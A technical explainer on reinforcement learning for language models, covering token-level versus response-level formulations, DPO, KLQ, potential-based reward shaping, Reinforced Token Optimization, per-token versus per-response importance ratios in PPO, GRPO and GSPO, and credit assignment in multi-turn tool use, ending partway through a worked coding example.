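$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

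Multiplying these factors along a response cancels every intermediate soft value and recovers the whole-response formula. This relies on deterministic transitions. If a user or a tool wrote some of the tokens, π* would also reweight those tokens, which no policy can do.

In the two-token example, every response except bb has reward 1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the soft value is log((3e + 1)/4) = 0.828 at the prompt, log e = 1 after a, and log((e + 1)/2) = 0.620 after b. The best policy therefore writes a first with probability 0.5 × exp(1 − 0.828) = 0.594. Its second token is a with probability 0.5 if the first was a, and 0.731 if the first was b. The whole-response formula gives the same probability of writing a first, since aa and ab each have probability 0.297.

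The soft value of 0.620 after b lies between the average reward there, 0.5, and the best reward, 1. A larger β moves it towards the average by penalizing departures from the reference policy more heavily, and a smaller β moves it towards the best. As β approaches 0, b becomes as good a start as a, because the policy can always follow b with a. The probability of starting with a then approaches only 2/3, since the policy splits its probability evenly among the three successful responses, two of which start with a.

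### DPO under both formulations

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, uses the formula for π* in reverse. If every reward function has a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some reward function, namely β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts that expression into the loss for training reward models:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

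The prompt term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, so training needs neither a reward model nor new samples.

The usual derivation of the DPO loss treats each response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues repeat it in the token-level MDP, starting from a preference model in which the reward of a response is the sum of its token rewards. The soft values of the intermediate prefixes cancel, and the soft value of the prompt cancels when the two responses are compared, so the result is the same loss. A developer can therefore run DPO without choosing between the two formulations.

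The token-level derivation adds an interpretation of each token's log-ratio. For the best policy, β log(π*/π_ref) is the change in soft value that the token causes. In the example:

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | +0.172 | 0 | +0.172 |
| ab | 1 | +0.172 | 0 | +0.172 |
| ba | 1 | −0.208 | +0.380 | +0.172 |
| bb | 0 | −0.208 | −0.620 | −0.828 |

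Each sum equals the reward minus the prompt's soft value (0.828). The log-ratios have the same signs as the exact token advantages computed earlier (+0.25, −0.25, +0.5 and −0.5), so a policy trained only on whole-response comparisons can learn credit for single tokens.

That credit may not be accurate in a trained model. The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the log-ratios over a response, so two policies that divide the same sums differently have the same loss on the training pairs. Only the optimal policy has exact soft advantages, and a finite set of comparisons doesn't determine that policy. How a trained model divides the sum depends on how the network generalises, and PPO's critic has the same weakness.

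Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO performs some credit assignment. They also show that searching for probable text under a DPO policy amounts to searching for high reward, because the formula for π* makes the most probable response the one with the highest r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x). Beam search, which keeps the few most probable prefixes at each step, improved on the ordinary outputs of their DPO model.

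### Learning token values instead of a policy

The token-level formula can also be the basis of an online algorithm. KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), the method that *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* introduces, estimates the value of choosing a token, Q(s, a), and derives the policy from it. Learning Q from scratch would throw away the fine-tuned model, so KLQ builds Q out of a policy and a soft value:

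$$Q_\theta(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

The policy π_θ starts as the supervised fine-tuned model, and V_θ is an extra output on the same network. Training minimizes the squared error between Q_θ and an estimate of the return, which uses λ to mix observed rewards with later value estimates, as in GAE. This updates the policy because π_θ is part of Q_θ, so the method uses no policy gradient or clipping.

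The KLQ paper proves that the method's updates match those of a PPO variant that penalises divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping. The proof assumes that each update minimises its loss exactly, which a few gradient steps don't do. The weight of the penalty depends on how far each update moves Q towards its target, and it is zero for a full step, which all the experiments use. In that case, the matching version of PPO would have only the usual KL penalty to limit its step size.

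The experiments used KLQ and PPO to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. The two methods reached similar reward-model scores in almost the same time, about five hours on four GPUs, although the settings came from a PPO library and had been tuned for PPO. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's answers to PPO's on both datasets at every KL weight tested. However, each comparison used only 32 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about 9 points, and the same prompts were used for every weight. The evidence that the two methods are about equally good at raising the reward is therefore stronger than the evidence that KLQ writes better answers.

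In a side experiment, λ = 0.95 was close to the best setting for KLQ, but Ahmadian and colleagues had found λ = 1 best for PPO on dialogues. Both experiments used critics of uncertain quality, so the difference probably reflects the critics more than the task.

### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Developers can also add token rewards deliberately, to tell the policy sooner how it is doing. The danger is that the policy then optimises the additions. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this. A potential Φ gives every prefix a number, such as a guess at how well the response is going, and token t earns the extra reward

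$$F_t = \gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such extras don't change the set of best policies. For text the proof is short. In the discounted sum of the extras, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} F_t = \gamma^{T}\, \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

If the potential of every finished response is zero, only −Φ(x) remains. This term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it shifts the objective by the same amount for every policy.

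The guarantee requires final potentials to be zero (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026) and the shaping to use the same discount as the return (*Agentic In-Context Learning*, 2026). Breaking the second condition has large effects on long responses. Suppose the potential stays at 0.8 until it drops to zero at the end, the shaping uses γ = 0.99 and the return uses γ = 1. The shaping terms then add up to −2.4 for a 200-token response and −8.8 for a 1,000-token one. That difference of 6.4 is much larger than a checker's reward of 1.

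The converse also holds in the token-level MDP at γ = 1, where any rearrangement of rewards that keeps each response's total the same is potential-based shaping. A prefix contains the whole history of the response, so the extra reward collected so far is a function of the prefix and can serve as the potential. A developer can check a scheme by adding up the extra rewards for two responses to the same prompt. If the totals differ, the scheme has changed the objective and may have changed the best policy.

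Many plausible bonuses can make a worse response score highest. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. For example, a bonus of 0.01 for each fluent token totals 2 in a fluent 200-token response and 10 in a fluent 1,000-token one. Even a bonus given once for reaching a milestone can change which response is best.

Sources disagree about potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* says the guarantee still holds, while *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a length predictor as the potential for language models, says it no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. For text, this is easy to resolve because training code usually scores a response after the policy has finished it, so one fixed version of the potential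 can score all its prefixes. The extra rewards then cancel within each response, even if the next batch uses a newer version.

Correct shaping has no effect in a whole-response method. GRPO sums the rewards within each response, and the shaping terms add up to −Φ(x) for every response in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes them. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) instead sets the prompt's potential to zero and keeps the finished response's potential, so the shaping terms add up to a bonus for the quality of the final reasoning. The paper presents this as leaving the best policy unchanged, but the bonus is a new reward, because two correct answers that would otherwise tie can now receive different rewards.

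Shaping also has no benefit when the critic is perfect. The value of a prefix in the shaped problem is its original value minus Φ, and this subtraction exactly offsets the extra reward in each temporal-difference residual. Shaping can help a poor critic, which then only has to learn the difference between the true value and the potential. VinePPO, TPPO and OPPO serve the same purpose by estimating credit better, without adding rewards. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) adds token rewards from a copy of the policy that sees privileged information during training.

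### Reinforced Token Optimization

The best-known attempt to supply token rewards in RLHF is Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), by Zhong and colleagues. Their counting argument for preferring the MDP to the bandit, described earlier, assumes that every token has a score, but people can't easily judge single tokens.

RTO gets the scores from DPO. Developers first train a DPO model on the human comparisons, then run PPO with the reward

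$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

plus β₃ times an ordinary reward model's score on the last token. Zhong and colleagues include that score to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short. No new human information enters, since the DPO model learns from the same comparisons as a reward model would. It only becomes available earlier in the response.

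They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to users' questions. The table gives percentage win rates, adjusted for the judge's preference for long or elaborately formatted answers. The last three rows show variants that test why RTO works.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
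|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| SimPO (a method related to DPO) | 25.46 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, token rewards paid at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, token rewards paid at the end of the response | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO, DPO total subtracted from the last token | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 and 4.1 points. It also matched PPO with about an eighth of the data, and it kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off.

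The comparison with the response-level variant is the most informative because each response gets the same total reward in both variants and only the timing differs. Giving the rewards token by token scored 5.9 points higher on one benchmark and 7.2 points higher on the other, and the sentence-level variant scored in between. By the cancellation argument, all three variants have the same best policy, so the gain came from easier learning.

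The variant in the last row is proper potential-based shaping. It subtracts the DPO total from the last token's reward, so each response's total reward is just the reward model's score, and it performed about as well as RTO. Unmodified RTO has a different objective. If the published weights (β₁ = 0.05, β₂ = 0.01) are taken at face value, its best policy is proportional to the reference policy times the fifth power of π_dpo/π_ref, times the usual factor for the reward model's score. The DPO factor alone therefore moves the policy five times as far from the reference policy, in log-probability, as the DPO model moved. Since the two objectives gave such similar results, PPO was probably far from the best policy in both cases.

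The cause of RTO's lead over PPO is less clear. The PPO baseline used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO used one with 1 billion, but the benchmark table has no run of plain PPO with the smaller model. PPO also ran at λ = 0.95, which makes the early tokens of a long response depend on the critic, and intermediate rewards should help most in that situation. PPO with λ at or close to 1 would have been a stronger baseline.

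In a separate experiment on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to PPO's 67 per cent of the time. But it also preferred the supervised fine-tuned model's summaries to PPO's 59 per cent of the time, on 100 samples, so the PPO run may have made the model worse and is a weak baseline. RTO's sample-efficiency theorem doesn't cover the practical algorithm, because it assumes a reward that is linear in known features and a deliberately pessimistic estimate of that reward, and the algorithm uses neither. There is good evidence that token rewards speed up PPO when its critic is poor and λ is well below 1, but it is unclear whether they would still help a well-tuned PPO.

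## Reusing old samples: probability ratios per token or per response

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, so strictly a developer should generate new responses after every update. Few do, because generation is slow. The model writes a response one token at a time, and extra hardware can produce more responses at once but can't make a long one finish sooner. Developers therefore sample a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the policy on each in turn. From the second mini-batch on, the responses come from a policy that is already a few updates old. (This old policy is different from the reference policy in the KL penalty, which usually stays fixed for much longer.)

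Reusing old samples can make training favor the wrong action. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give an example with three actions that earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, which the old policy chose with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58. REINFORCE weights each action by its frequency times its advantage, which is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 for the second action and only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the best one. If training keeps reusing samples from this old policy, it settles on the second-best action because the old policy chose it six times as often as the best one.

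*Importance sampling* corrects for this by multiplying each sample by a probability ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right]$$

A response that is twice as likely under the current policy as under the old one gets a weight of 2. The identity is exact for any f, provided that the old policy could have produced every response the current one can.

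### The product and its substitutes

If the response is a single action, the ratio in this formula is the probability of the whole response under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. By the chain rule, it is the product of the token ratios

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO and GRPO never compute the product. They give each token its own ratio w_t and maximise the sum over tokens of

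$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where A_t is the token's advantage and ε is often about 0.2. SPPO does the same, although it gives every token in a response one shared advantage. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For a token with a positive advantage, the gradient drops to zero once the current policy gives the token more than 1.2 times its old probability. For a token with a negative advantage, it drops to zero once the probability has fallen below 0.8 times its old value.

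Weighting each token by its own ratio differs from weighting the whole response by the product of the ratios. In the two-token example, suppose the old policy chose each token with probability 0.5 and the current policy writes a with probability 0.8 at both steps. Every a then has a ratio of 1.6 and every b a ratio of 0.4. The table shows the exact weight of each response and two substitutes. The first is 1 plus the sum of w_t − 1 over the tokens, which is what using the ratios separately amounts to. The second is the geometric mean of the ratios.

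| Response | Reward | Product | 1 plus sum of changes | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 2.56 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| ab | 1 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| ba | 1 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| bb | 0 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Estimated average reward | | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

The old policy earned 0.75 on average, and the current one earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Only the product gives this value. The sum gives 1.05, which is impossible because the reward never exceeds 1. It adds the gain from changing only the first token (0.15) to the gain from changing only the second (also 0.15), but these gains overlap because a response that begins with the token a succeeds whatever comes next.

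The gaps widen quickly with length. Suppose every token in a response has a ratio of 1.01:

| Weight | 47 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.60 | about 21,000 |
| 1 plus sum of changes | 1.47 | 11 |
| Geometric mean | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The sum approximates the product fairly well at 47 tokens, the average answer length of the REINFORCE-trained model in Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue experiment, but at 1,000 tokens it is too small by a factor of about 1,900.

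The product of the per-token ratios is exact, but its variance is so high that it is nearly useless for long responses. Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps the ratio of the sampled token is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, both inside the usual clipping range. The average weight of a response is 1, as it should be, but the mean square of the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, again about 21,000. A typical response has a weight of about 0.007, and a few have weights in the thousands. By the usual rule of thumb, 21,000 such responses carry about as much information as one new response from the current policy.

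### Why token ratios can work

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, work out when token ratios are an acceptable replacement for the product. The paper, from the Qwen team at Alibaba, appeared in December. It starts from the whole-response objective and writes each token ratio as 1 + δ_t, where δ_t is small. Multiplying out gives

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) = 1 + \sum_{t} \delta_t + \sum_{s<t} \delta_s \delta_t + \dots \;\approx\; 1 + \sum_{t} \delta_t$$

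The last step drops every term that contains two or more δ's. With the reward included, the gradient of what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

This is REINFORCE with one ratio per token. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation of the whole-response objective. If the two policies are identical, every w_t is 1 and the gradient is exact.

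The derivation requires each δ_t to be small, but in a long response that is not enough. If δ_t = 0.01 for each of 1,000 tokens, the first-order terms add up to 10, the neglected second-order terms to about 50 and the third-order terms to about 166. The approximation is accurate only if the combined change over the whole response is small. In practice, δ_t is positive for some tokens and negative for others, so the sums partly cancel, but the allowable change per token still shrinks as responses get longer.

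Zheng and colleagues divide the gap between the two policies into two factors. Writing μ_old for the policy that actually generated the text and π_old for the same parameters in the training software, the ratio is

$$\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{numerical mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

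Staleness comes from updates made since the batch was sampled. The mismatch exists even without updates, because developers generate text with one program and train with another. The two programs round numbers differently and often store them at different precision, so the same parameters give slightly different probabilities.

Both factors are worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many subnetworks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. A ratio that should be about 1 is then wrong by a factor of 900.

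### Experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on a mixture-of-experts model built from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The model trained on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 or 0 and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. To make the mismatch between sampling and training large, they sampled with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones. Their algorithm, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with a group-average baseline, one probability ratio per token and PPO's clipping rule. Each update used 1,024 responses.

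In the on-policy runs, the model generated a new batch for every update, so the ratio corrected only the numerical mismatch and there was nothing to clip. This version was the most stable and scored best on three competition benchmarks. Without the ratio, training soon collapsed, and the policy's entropy (the spread of its next-token probabilities) dropped sharply. The ratio can therefore be necessary even when a developer never reuses samples.

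Dividing each response's loss by its length kept training stable but lowered the scores. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the division breaking the first-order approximation. More exactly, the division changes the objective, as it does in GRPO, which would explain both results.

The off-policy runs sampled 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 responses at a time and made two, four or eight updates from each batch. These runs also needed clipping and *Routing Replay*, which records the experts the model used for each token and makes it use the same ones during training. Omitting either caused training to collapse early. With two updates per batch, Routing Replay worked better when it stored the experts that the training program selected. With four or eight, it worked better when it stored the experts that the sampling program had used. Storing the training program's choices could not keep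 training stable at high reuse.

Once training was stable, on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores. Reuse therefore saved time without improving the final model.

These results fit the theory but don't test it in isolation. Routing Replay brings the ratios closer to 1, but it also changes the policy that training optimises, because the model no longer selects its own experts. In the on-policy runs, it reduced the mismatch but brought no gain. Whether it helps depends on which effect is larger, and the first-order argument isn't enough to predict which. The experiments also cover only one family of models, at an unusually low sampling precision.

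### GSPO's ratio for the whole response

Five months earlier, the same team had argued against token ratios altogether in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They blamed these ratios for the collapses they had seen when training large models with GRPO, which they often couldn't fix by reverting to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the clipping range. They called GRPO's objective "ill-posed" and proposed optimising over whole responses, since rewards are given to whole responses.

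They argue in part that importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, whereas GRPO has only one sampled token for each prefix. This argument seems weak, because a whole-response ratio also uses a single sample of each response, and in both cases the averaging happens across the batch. The better argument is that GRPO adds noise by multiplying each token's gradient by a different ratio, since those ratios can fluctuate a great deal in a mixture-of-experts model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10 per cent of the experts selected for the same response changed after a single update.

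Their algorithm, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with one number per response, the geometric mean:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log w_t\right)$$

The root keeps the ratio in the same numerical range for all lengths. GSPO then applies PPO's clipping rule to s(y) and the response's advantage, so it keeps or drops a response as a whole. Its gradient is

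$$s(y)\; A(y)\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Every token in a response has the same weight, whereas in GRPO each has its own w_t.

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. GSPO trained stably and scored higher on the 2024 AIME and two programming benchmarks with the same amount of computation. It also converged without Routing Replay, which GRPO needed. They carefully tuned GRPO's clipping range to 0.2 below 1 and 0.27 above. GSPO's range was much narrower, 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above, because averaging over a response keeps the probability ratio much closer to 1. Clipping still affected a share of tokens about a hundred times as large in GSPO as in GRPO.

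This is good evidence that GSPO is more robust for mixture-of-experts models, but it doesn't show that token ratios are wrong in principle. In its December experiments, the team clipped token by token and found that this worked well enough, but it did not run GSPO for comparison.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit, and it proposes a hybrid of token and response ratios. But a probability ratio measures how much the policy's probability for a token has changed since it sampled that token, not whether the token was a good choice. Credit comes from the advantage, which GRPO already shares across the response. For tasks with several turns, Zheng and colleagues suggest a variant of GSPO that combines the shared ratio with a separate advantage for each token.

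### Is the geometric mean a valid correction?

The importance-sampling identity holds for every f only with the product, so the geometric mean is another approximation. In the two-token example, using it gave an estimate of 0.80 for the current policy's average reward, which is closer to the old policy's 0.75 than to the correct 0.96.

The reason is the exponent 1/T. *ReSPO* (2026) shows that, for responses of a fixed length T, weighting the old samples by the geometric mean is equivalent to sampling from a mixture of the two policies, proportional to

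$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 - 1/T}\; \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1/T}$$

At 1,000 tokens, the current policy enters this formula with an exponent of 0.001. The weighted samples still describe almost exactly the old policy.

The correction also treats responses of different lengths inconsistently. *VESPO* (2026) points out that length normalisation biases the estimator. Two responses whose log-ratios average 0.01 per token both get a weight of 1.01, whatever their lengths, but the exact weights are 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 22,000 for a 1,000-token one. Both papers instead propose applying one fixed function to the unnormalised product, so that length affects the weight only through the size of the actual policy shift.

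GSPO's clipping limits have the same length dependence. A response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient when the geometric mean of its per-token probability ratios exceeds 1.0004. That threshold lets the response's probability rise by 4 per cent if it has 100 tokens, by 49 per cent if it has 1,000, and 55-fold if it has 10,000.

With s(y) this close to 1, multiplying a gradient by it changes almost nothing. The probability of a 1,000-token response would have to shrink by a factor of about 10⁴⁶ for the geometric mean of its token ratios to fall to 0.9. In practice, GSPO therefore uses the ratio to filter out some responses and weights the rest about equally. Yao and colleagues suspect this too, and their preliminary experiments support it.

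GSPO and the token-level objective are also similar at first order. For small changes, the geometric mean is about 1 + (1/T) Σδ_t, which is the token-level expansion with the changes divided by length. If all responses have the same length, the two methods have the same gradient direction at the first update from a batch. They behave differently as the policy moves away from the one that generated the samples, and only GSPO divides by length, which lowered scores in the December experiments.

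Some form of length normalisation may still be unavoidable when the whole response is the action. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) train diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked response and fill in tokens over several steps in any order. These models have no convenient probability for each token given the ones before it, so token ratios have no clear meaning. Ou and colleagues used a whole-response ratio, built from an estimate of the response's probability. They found the raw ratio "practically unusable", but it worked once they normalised it by length, as GSPO does. On Sudoku puzzles, the version with separate token ratios learned at first and then collapsed, while the whole-response version kept improving.

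### Clipping in short and long responses

Before these papers, clipping had seemed unnecessary in RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO clipped its loss less than 5 per cent of the time on average, for every model and dataset they tried. They took this to mean that the policy changed slowly and training was close to on-policy. PPO did no worse when they removed clipping, or when they removed the ratio as well.

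Their responses were short. With Llama-7B on the dialogue data, the policy-gradient methods averaged between 16.5 and about 61 tokens per response. With so few tokens, a small shift at each one barely changes the response's total probability, so the first-order approximation is accurate.

A low clipping rate is much weaker evidence that the policy has changed little when responses are long, because it counts only tokens whose individual ratios are far from 1. In the example where every token's ratio is 1.01, PPO would clip none of the 1,000 tokens, although the response has become 21,000 times as probable. The comparison with GSPO also supports this, since GRPO clipped very few tokens in a setting where it could not converge without Routing Replay.

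Plain REINFORCE can also fail on fairly short responses when the samples are stale. Yao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and updated the sampling model only at intervals. Plain REINFORCE collapsed, but GRPO did not. A version that kept GRPO's clipping rule but dropped the ratio from the gradient did as well as GRPO, so the ratio was not essential in this setting. Widening the clipping range from 0.2 on both sides to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up training without making it unstable, except when all the samples came from the initial policy.

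This result does not contradict the collapse without a ratio in the December experiments, because the two experiments removed different corrections. Yao and colleagues removed the correction for staleness but kept the clipping, which already limits staleness. Zheng and colleagues removed the correction for numerical mismatch, in runs where clipping could not act.

Li and colleagues (not the OPPO group) found that clipping can even hurt. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics with GRPO, using separate programs for sampling and training. With token ratios, adding PPO's clipping lowered scores and widened the gap between the two programs. They attribute this to the asymmetry of the clipping rule. If a token's ratio is far above 1 and its advantage is negative, PPO leaves the ratio unclipped, which makes sense when the policy has moved towards a bad choice. But if the large ratio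 is only numerical noise, that noise enters the gradient unclipped. MiniRL avoids part of this problem by using only the staleness factor to decide what to clip, and by capping the full ratio at 5.

Theoretical bounds guarantee little for long responses. Li and colleagues bound the error in the first-order estimate of how much an update changes average reward. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 between the policies at each token, the classical bound is 1,677, although the reward never exceeds 1. Their own best bound, which needs more favourable assumptions, is 4.1, still too large to guarantee anything.

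Both numbers overstate the likely error. The KL divergence over the whole response is at most 0.41, so by a standard inequality the average reward changes by at most about 0.45. If no single ratio is far from 1, the first-order estimate can't exceed about 0.45 either, so the error is at most about 0.9. The same calculation for 47 tokens gives about 0.1. So a per-token shift that is safe in a chat answer could make the estimate worthless in a long chain of reasoning.

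Several groups have therefore replaced the uniform token limit. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits early tokens more tightly than late ones, because a change near the start affects everything written after it, and also limits the total shift so far. Li and colleagues drop an entire response if the divergence at any one token exceeds a threshold. This kept training stable in their runs, as did a limit on the average divergence. But a long response has more tokens that can cross the threshold, so the rule discards long chains of reasoning more often than short ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

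## Conversations and tool use: when text comes from outside the model

So far the policy has written every token after the prompt. An assistant that talks to a user, queries a search engine or runs code writes only part of the text. It produces one complete output (a turn), waits for a reply, and continues from the text that now includes both. The bandit reduction no longer holds when replies come from outside the model, but the policy gradient stays almost the same.

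### Where the reduction fails

Write a_k for the policy's output in turn k, o_k for the reply, and h_k for the history before the turn, which contains the prompt and all earlier outputs and replies. An exchange of N turns has probability

$$D(x)\;\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\,P(o_1 \mid h_1, a_1)\;\pi(a_2 \mid h_2)\,P(o_2 \mid h_2, a_2)\cdots\pi(a_N \mid h_N)$$

The reduction needed every factor P to be 1, which was true when each transition only appended the policy's own token. Here P(o_k | h_k, a_k) is the probability of a particular reply o_k from a person or program, which can be anything from 0 to 1 and is usually unknown.

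In the number-guessing game from *GEM*, a policy that had to write its ten guesses in advance would cover only 20 per cent of the 50 possible targets, but one that reads the replies can always win by binary search. The best fixed response is therefore much worse than the best strategy for reacting to the replies, whereas for the Rubik's cube the two were equally good.

The replies in this game follow a fixed rule. They look random only because the policy can't see the target, so the problem is *partially observable*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives practical examples. A policy can observe a database only through the results of its queries, and a file system only through the commands it has run. Web pages change between visits, and calls to outside services sometimes time out.

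Taking the whole history as the state restores the Markov condition, because the probability of the next reply given everything the policy has seen is well defined. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with unknown, random transitions. But the history can get too long for the model. Yang and colleagues describe a method that periodically replaces past turns with a short summary. If the summary omits something that matters later, the hidden part of the state then includes some of the policy's own past.

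The gradient is much easier to handle, because the factors P don't depend on the model's parameters and vanish when we differentiate the logarithm of the probability above. This leaves a sum over the tokens that the policy wrote. Training software therefore *masks* the outside tokens, which means that the model reads them but they contribute no gradient term. Masking involves no approximation, and without it a high reward would train the policy to write text resembling the tool's output. A baseline would not cancel this effect, because the tool, not the policy, chose those tokens.

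### Three ways to model an exchange

Developers can treat the whole exchange as one episode with a single reward R. Every token the policy wrote then gets the same advantage, for example R minus the average reward of other attempts at the same task. Developers usually take this one-action view with GRPO, and Liu and colleagues note that it turns the problem back into a contextual bandit. That is accurate for the estimator, but the policy could not choose the whole "action" in advance, because other parties write some of the text.

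**The turn-level MDP.** The state is the history h_k, the action is the complete output a_k, and the transition appends a_k and the reply. Each turn can have its own reward r_k, and γ applies once per turn:

$$J_{\text{turn}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,k-1}\, r_k\right]$$

The contextual bandit is the turn-level MDP with N = 1. The sum then has one term, with γ⁰ = 1, and the output has no later history to influence. The objective is therefore the average of r(x, a₁) over prompts and outputs, which is J_resp.

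*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) applies a two-level formulation to language models. The upper level is a turn-level MDP, and each turn contains a token-level MDP. The only reward in the token-level MDP comes at the end of the output and equals the turn's estimated advantage. The lower level is therefore ordinary RLHF with a turn-level critic in place of the reward model.

Their critic learns from stored exchanges, moving its estimate for an output towards that turn's reward plus the discounted value of the next history. To update the policy, the program samples a new output for a stored history and scores it with the critic. This step needs no reply from the environment, so old exchanges can be reused.

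ArCHer (Zhou et al., 2024) uses a turn-level critic and was tested on small problems such as Twenty Questions, in which GPT-2 had to guess a hidden word from a list of 157 and lost a point for every turn without the right answer. ArCHer reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000. PPO discards its data after each iteration, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the turn-level critic from the effect of reusing data. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the bound on the critic's error is smaller by a factor of γ√L at the turn level, where L is the maximum number of tokens per turn. For 64 tokens and γ = 0.95 the factor is 7.6, but it compares two upper bounds and is weak evidence about the errors of actual critics.

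### Credit in a three-turn coding task

Suppose the policy has to fix a bug in a program and receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass after its third turn. It normally succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

- In turn 1 it means to run the tests but calls a clean-up tool, which deletes a settings file that the program needs. The tool replies with a list of deleted files or just with "done", each half the time. The chance of success falls to 0.3 with the list and 0.1 without it, or 0.2 on average. This time the list appears.
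- In turn 2 it opens the source code, as it usually would, and the chance of success stays at 0.3.
- In turn 3 it rewrites the settings file and corrects the bug. The tests pass.

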